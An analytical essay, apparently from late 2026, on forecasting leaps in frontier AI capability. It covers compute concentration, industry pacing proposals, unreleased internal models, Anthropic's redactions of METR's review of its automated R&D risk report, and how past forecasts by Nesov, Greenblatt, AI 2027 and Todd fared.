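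The deal did not change the number of chips in the world, but it roughly halved what one of the five best-equipped developers could do with its existing chips. If thirty companies had each owned a small share of the chips, a contract between two of them would hardly have affected the date of the next jump. The small number of companies also helped forecasters, because a deal this large between two famous rivals was certain to attract attention, and a forecaster could revise both estimates as soon as it became public.

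Outsiders could not tell from the deal how Anthropic would use the chips. The company's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it may have needed most of Colossus 1 to serve its customers.

A company can also choose to stop competing at the frontier. Siegler noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading there, although both companies still had teams trying to build frontier models. In the simple model, going from five developers to four moves the average date of the first finish from 2.0 months to 2.4 and raises the standard deviation from 1.7 months to 2.0. Losing one developer out of thirty would barely change either figure.

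### If companies agree on a pace

Several executives now say they want the industry to slow down together. If they manage it, the date of the next capability jump will depend partly on what they agree. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Altman had said in August that the industry would eventually have to cooperate on common safety standards.

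In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles that a law might contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. The last two would directly affect when models appear.

The speed limit is a waiting period between having a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. If a company normally takes six months to get from one frontier model to the next and can do nothing useful during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8 percent, and 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 33 to 49 percent. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But if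 AI is responsible for much of the recent acceleration, as METR guesses it is at Anthropic, even a partial effect would matter.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes pacing the frontier by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule sets no dates, so a forecaster would have to predict when a model will reach the threshold and then when the people in charge will be satisfied with its safeguards. That may well be harder than predicting when a training run will end.

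A rule against releasing models before a fixed date would greatly help forecasters. Suppose each of the four developers finishes at a random time in the year, and none may release its model before the end of month six. The chance that at least one is ready by then is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94 percent. If every company that was ready released its model as soon as the rule allowed, a forecaster could name the day with 94 percent confidence. On average, two of the four would be ready by then, so two leap-sized models might come out on the same day.

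That confidence depends on the rule staying in force. If there were a 30 percent chance of it collapsing before month six, the 94 percent would fall to about 66. A company that thinks it is losing has more reason to break an agreement than the leader, which may prefer a pace that keeps it ahead. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. A government could enforce a rule on unwilling companies, but it could also change the rule, as the events of June showed.

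For now, forecasters have only voluntary steps to consider. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures unilateral first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time, and he rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. The pacing proposals therefore give forecasters reason to allow for later dates, but not yet to expect any particular one.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy makes forecasting harder when there are few developers. A company that discloses nothing leaves forecasters without information on about 3 percent of the field if it is one of thirty developers of equal size, but on a quarter of the field if it is one of four.

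Much of what the companies hide is finished work. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two dates for Claude Mythos Preview, when employees got access and when it was released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses another model, which the company's August 2026 risk report calls only "Model 2". It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialized Model 2 for internal work, or thought it too capable or too dangerous to release.

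The gap between finishing a model and releasing it varies a lot. Astra had produced its mathematical results by August 2, so some version of it was finished at least 32 days before release. One unreleased model on Anthropic's December chart dates from August, so its gap is more than three months, and Anthropic may never release it.

This variation can matter more than uncertainty about the training run itself. Suppose a forecaster knows to within three months when one company will finish, which is a standard deviation of 0.9 months. If the gap before release could be anything from one to six months, it has a standard deviation of 1.4 months. The two together give

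√(0.9² + 1.4²) ≈ 1.7 months

Even if the forecaster knew the finishing date exactly, the release date would still have a standard deviation of 1.4 months.

The gap between first internal use and release can also change which company seems to be first. When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. OpenAI was presumably comparing Astra with models it could test, but Anthropic had had Model 2 since at least mid-July. The release date matters to people who want to know when customers will get a better model, but people worried about AI speeding up AI research need the date of first internal use, which outsiders usually learn much later or not at all.

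### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Outside evaluators can see some of this hidden work, but they can't always report it. Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company on the condition that Anthropic could redact non-public information from whatever they published. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

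Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is an obstacle for the fifth premise, because the details that would help a forecaster most, such as which new method worked and how much it helped, are also the ones a competitor would most like to have. Companies competing closely have good commercial reasons to hide them. Anthropic was similarly guarded about Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company credits the gains it could identify to human research and says it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. The company also calls this the evidence it is least able to back up in public, so outsiders can't judge whether the same kind of advance is likely to happen again soon.

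The redactions probably did not hide a clear answer, though. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have helped outsiders form their own views, but they might have disagreed just as much.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would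 have been more informative.

The difference mattered because a factor of two is an important line in Anthropic's safety threshold for accelerating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, while Anthropic's report covered events only up to July 15. At 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, the company's models would have gained about nine points in those sixteen weeks. A warning this late is still useful for checking a company's claims, but much of the progress it warns about has already happened.

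### What the companies have begun to publish

OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves partly offset this secrecy because both include unreleased models that outsiders would normally have heard about much later.

Anthropic reported that its unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher on the company's index than its best public model. By early December, a forecaster could reasonably expect one of Anthropic's next major releases to bring a gain of about that size, without estimating chips, compute or loss. Data center evidence could not have supported that forecast. It could still fail if Anthropic keeps the model to itself or weakens it before release. Such a forecast also covers only models that already exist, and by Aaron Staley's estimate this one was almost exactly on trend, so it was not a jump.

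Anthropic's announcement of its delay may be the most useful disclosure about runs that have not finished. It made any forecast that assumed a November start wrong, but outsiders also learned which month the company now has in mind, which companies rarely disclose in advance. The announcement did not include the run's size or length, and because the delay is "at least six weeks", the run could start later.

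The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may learn much more. Amodei says the company has begun working with them and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. If they can see the training schedule at every leading company, they will be the first people able to follow all of those companies closely. Whether others can then forecast better depends on what the companies let the evaluators publish. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but predicting the date of the next jump would require the details that Anthropic removed.

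## How earlier forecasts of the next leap fared

Outsiders were forecasting leaps in AI long before evaluators began working inside Anthropic, and several of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Some forecasters reasoned from hardware, as the five premises require, while others extended past trends. Some predicted only that a leap would come, and others named a date, a size, a company or a particular ability.

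### Forecasts from chips and data centers

Nesov has made some of the most detailed public forecasts based on hardware. Around the end of 2024, he wrote that companies were building training systems that would draw about a gigawatt of power. Such a system could train a model with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 60 times the compute used to train the models then in use, and he expected to see the effect in late 2026.

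Much larger models arrived in 2026, roughly when Nesov expected. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and he guesses that it and Anthropic's Fable 5 are both more than ten times the size of GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was out by April, sooner than he had expected. But he now puts the large models of 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of his original figure. The companies haven't published these numbers, so his forecasts of size can often be checked only against his own later guesses.

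Nesov's compute forecasts for 2025 were worse. He expected models trained with 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP to become ubiquitous that year, but outsiders' estimates put only a few in that range: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, by his own estimate, GPT-4.5. For Anthropic, he started from a cluster Amazon was building, with chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Anthropic had said this was more than five times the computing power behind its current models, so he inferred that those had used about 50,000 H100s. He predicted that Anthropic's models of mid to late 2025 would be trained with 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

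After Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, Nesov told backslashN that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, so his forecast for that model was at least five times too high. Amazon built the cluster, but Anthropic seems to have used far less of its capacity for each model than Nesov assumed.

He did much better at naming the companies. In 2025 he listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the five with frontier training compute that were trying to build artificial general intelligence. He saw no other serious contender for 2026. The same five lead Epoch AI's estimates of chips at the end of 2025, although the estimates leave out Chinese developers.

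Predicting the order among the five was harder. Nesov at first considered only Google and OpenAI certain to have enough compute in 2026. In a later forecast, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, he expected Google and Anthropic to take the next step in late 2026 or early 2027, with OpenAI only catching up to their late-2025 models. Anthropic took that step months earlier than he forecast, and OpenAI went well beyond its rivals' late-2025 models with Astra. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI and called their contest "too close to call". Nesov's prediction that OpenAI would catch up for a time in 2026 looks better in hindsight, partly because it was less specific.

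Nesov also used hardware to predict prices. In April 2026, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos, and he expected this to fall to about $10 by the end of the year as newer servers became common. According to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens.

Nesov was less accurate about release dates, even with a leak about the state of a training run. On March 24, 2026, an article reported that OpenAI had only recently finished pretraining Spud. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on April 23, but Nesov thought GPT-5.5 was probably a different model because so little time had passed.

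Nesov's longer-term forecasts can't be scored yet, but one of their starting points already looks doubtful. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the compute for Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and projects 2 × 10^28 for a model of 2028. Nesov expects that model to surpass Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5. But he also assumed that Mythos 5 took at most about four times the compute of Opus 4, which he now puts at 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would limit Mythos 5 to about 3 × 10^26, less than a quarter of his figure for it. He adds that an algorithmic advance could come suddenly at any time.

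In March 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that the training compute of frontier models could reach 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s. The compute of the largest models was then doubling about every seven months, which would mean 16-fold growth between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2025. Grok 4, released that July, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 if the usual estimates are right, so growth was slightly ahead of this pace. The same rate would mean 86-fold growth by December 2026, to about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders can't tell whether any model has reached that.

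Scharre also expected rising costs to produce an oligopoly at the frontier, and they largely have. But he underestimated how quickly others would follow. He projected that developers without access to better chips would match a frontier model two to three years later. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind on Epoch AI's index. His projection assumed no hardware improvements at all, which may not be true of the Chinese companies, but the difference is still large. A forecaster who relied on his estimate would have ignored companies that were only months behind the frontier.

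He did not try to predict particular abilities. He considered them hard to foresee and gave this as a reason to set up regulation before any harm occurred.

### Large runs without a jump

Most of these forecasts predict only compute or model size. Ryan Greenblatt tried to predict what a model could do with the extra compute. Early in 2025, he saw fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and might get larger training runs to work well. On that view, the best model could have had a time horizon of eight hours by August.

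In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was therefore roughly 50 percent faster than its historical rate, but the very large jump that had been forecast did not happen. He also thought the data fitted a single bump when o3 came out, followed by progress closer to the old pace.

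Greenblatt was struck by this because companies had finished several runs "much bigger than GPT-4", including GPT-5, by his count. GPT-5 is a weak example because its estimated compute is only about three times GPT-4's, and Greenblatt doubted that it had a substantially better pretrained model. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are better examples, since both came from much larger runs and neither made a clear jump. But o3 may have caused the year's one bump with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Someone forecasting from run size alone would have expected the jump from the wrong models.

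A lack of jumps was also a poor guide to what came next. Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent. He predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028. If two weeks means 80 working hours, his forecast implies about 5 hours for March 2026 and 16 hours for December 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March was about 12 hours, and the low end of its interval was just above the 5 hours implied by Greenblatt's forecast. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by April, more than half a year ahead of his forecast.

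Part of that gap may come from a change in METR's tests. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) found in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that a new version of the tests showed a faster trend than the old one. But Anthropic's progress on its capability index also sped up from October 2025, two months after Greenblatt wrote that he saw no particular reason to expect this.

### How far trend forecasts moved in 2026

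*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who work at the group, compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75 percent.

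The group's main forecast is for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one.

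That second change exposes a weakness of the method, because a forecaster can extend the trend in time horizons perfectly and still not know where on it the important event lies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon was enough. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would steepen. The group therefore added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI's help) as measures.

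Coding uplift was the group's favourite. In its simplest version, the method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of about 21 months (5 × log₂ 19), and so a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which he calculated from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date becomes November 2027. With the original doubling time but a current uplift of only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lower limit, it becomes spring 2030.

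All three measures led to similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. It said that its overall forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's median was now November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. These forecasts were conditional on companies going as fast as they technically can, so deliberate delays such as Anthropic's would not be evidence against them.

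The forecasts stayed stable for twelve weeks, until November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

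METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before caused the change. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone is speeding progress up by

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project also got 1.7, and calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The new dates therefore depend heavily on METR's guess of 80 percent. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began.

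The agreement between the three measures in August was less reassuring than it seemed, because none of them showed how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. The predictions in *AI 2027* looked too fast in February and August, but too slow by one important measure in November.

### Forecasts of particular results

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared a much wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

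| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32 percent (Todd) | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

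Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. He says he underestimated progress partly because, in early 2025, he doubted that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to allow for the shape of benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

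FrontierMath scores rose about four times as fast as Todd expected, measured on the S-shaped curve behind the capability index. Progress along that curve is the change in ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the score. Todd expected 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, a gain of 4.2 units in about four years. The real scores gained 3.2 units in the nine months to September 2026. Epoch AI's overall index showed no such acceleration, so a forecaster who had predicted the index correctly could still have missed the leap in mathematics.

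Experts' forecasts for mathematical research were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd writes that it "seems to have" solved a Millennium problem that September. He had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he expected a larger gap between AI's performance on problems with known answers and on original research.

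Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His end-of-2026 revenue forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies may turn out too high.

### Which method did best

| Question | Reasoning from hardware | Extending trends |
|---|---|---|
| Will a leap come? | Good for larger models in 2026, poor for abilities in 2025 | Cannot predict a departure from the trend |
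| When? | Within about half a year for the models of 2026 | Good on an overall index while the pace is steady |
| How large? | Poor, with some compute estimates at least five times too high | Good until the pace changes |
| Which company? | Good for the short list, poor for the order | Little help without separate trends for each company |
| Which abilities? | Little help | Poor for mathematics |

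A simple test supports the verdict on overall indices. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. Adding six months of progress at 15.5 points a year gives a forecast of about 162 for May 2026. The best model in Epoch AI's table that month scored 159. The error equals about two months of progress and is well within the uncertainty of the scores. The same method would have failed for Anthropic's models, whose pace of improvement had just roughly doubled.

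These verdicts are based on very few cases, and the cases aren't independent. Almost every forecast Todd scored covers the same period of fast progress, so one acceleration made many of them too slow. Greenblatt's disappointment suggests that cautious forecasters would have scored better in a similar exercise in August 2025.

People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. If 20 people each have a 10 percent chance of naming the right quarter for a leap, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds by luck. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". One correct prediction isn't enough to tell whether Schmidt understood something the surveyed researchers had missed.

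A single failed forecast is weak evidence of poor forecasting. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted with 80 percent confidence that, by the end of the year, AI without special training would not play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But forecasts made with 80 percent confidence should be wrong one time in five, and only a long list of scored predictions can show whether they are.

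Forecasts of actual jumps have had even fewer tests. The best candidates for such jumps since 2024 are reasoning models and, more doubtfully, Mythos. The gain from reasoning models came mainly from a new training method, which counting chips would not have revealed. Mythos fits the hardware argument better, because it was a much larger model and Nesov had expected models of that size in 2026. But it came months before he expected the next step, and he had predicted its size better than its abilities.
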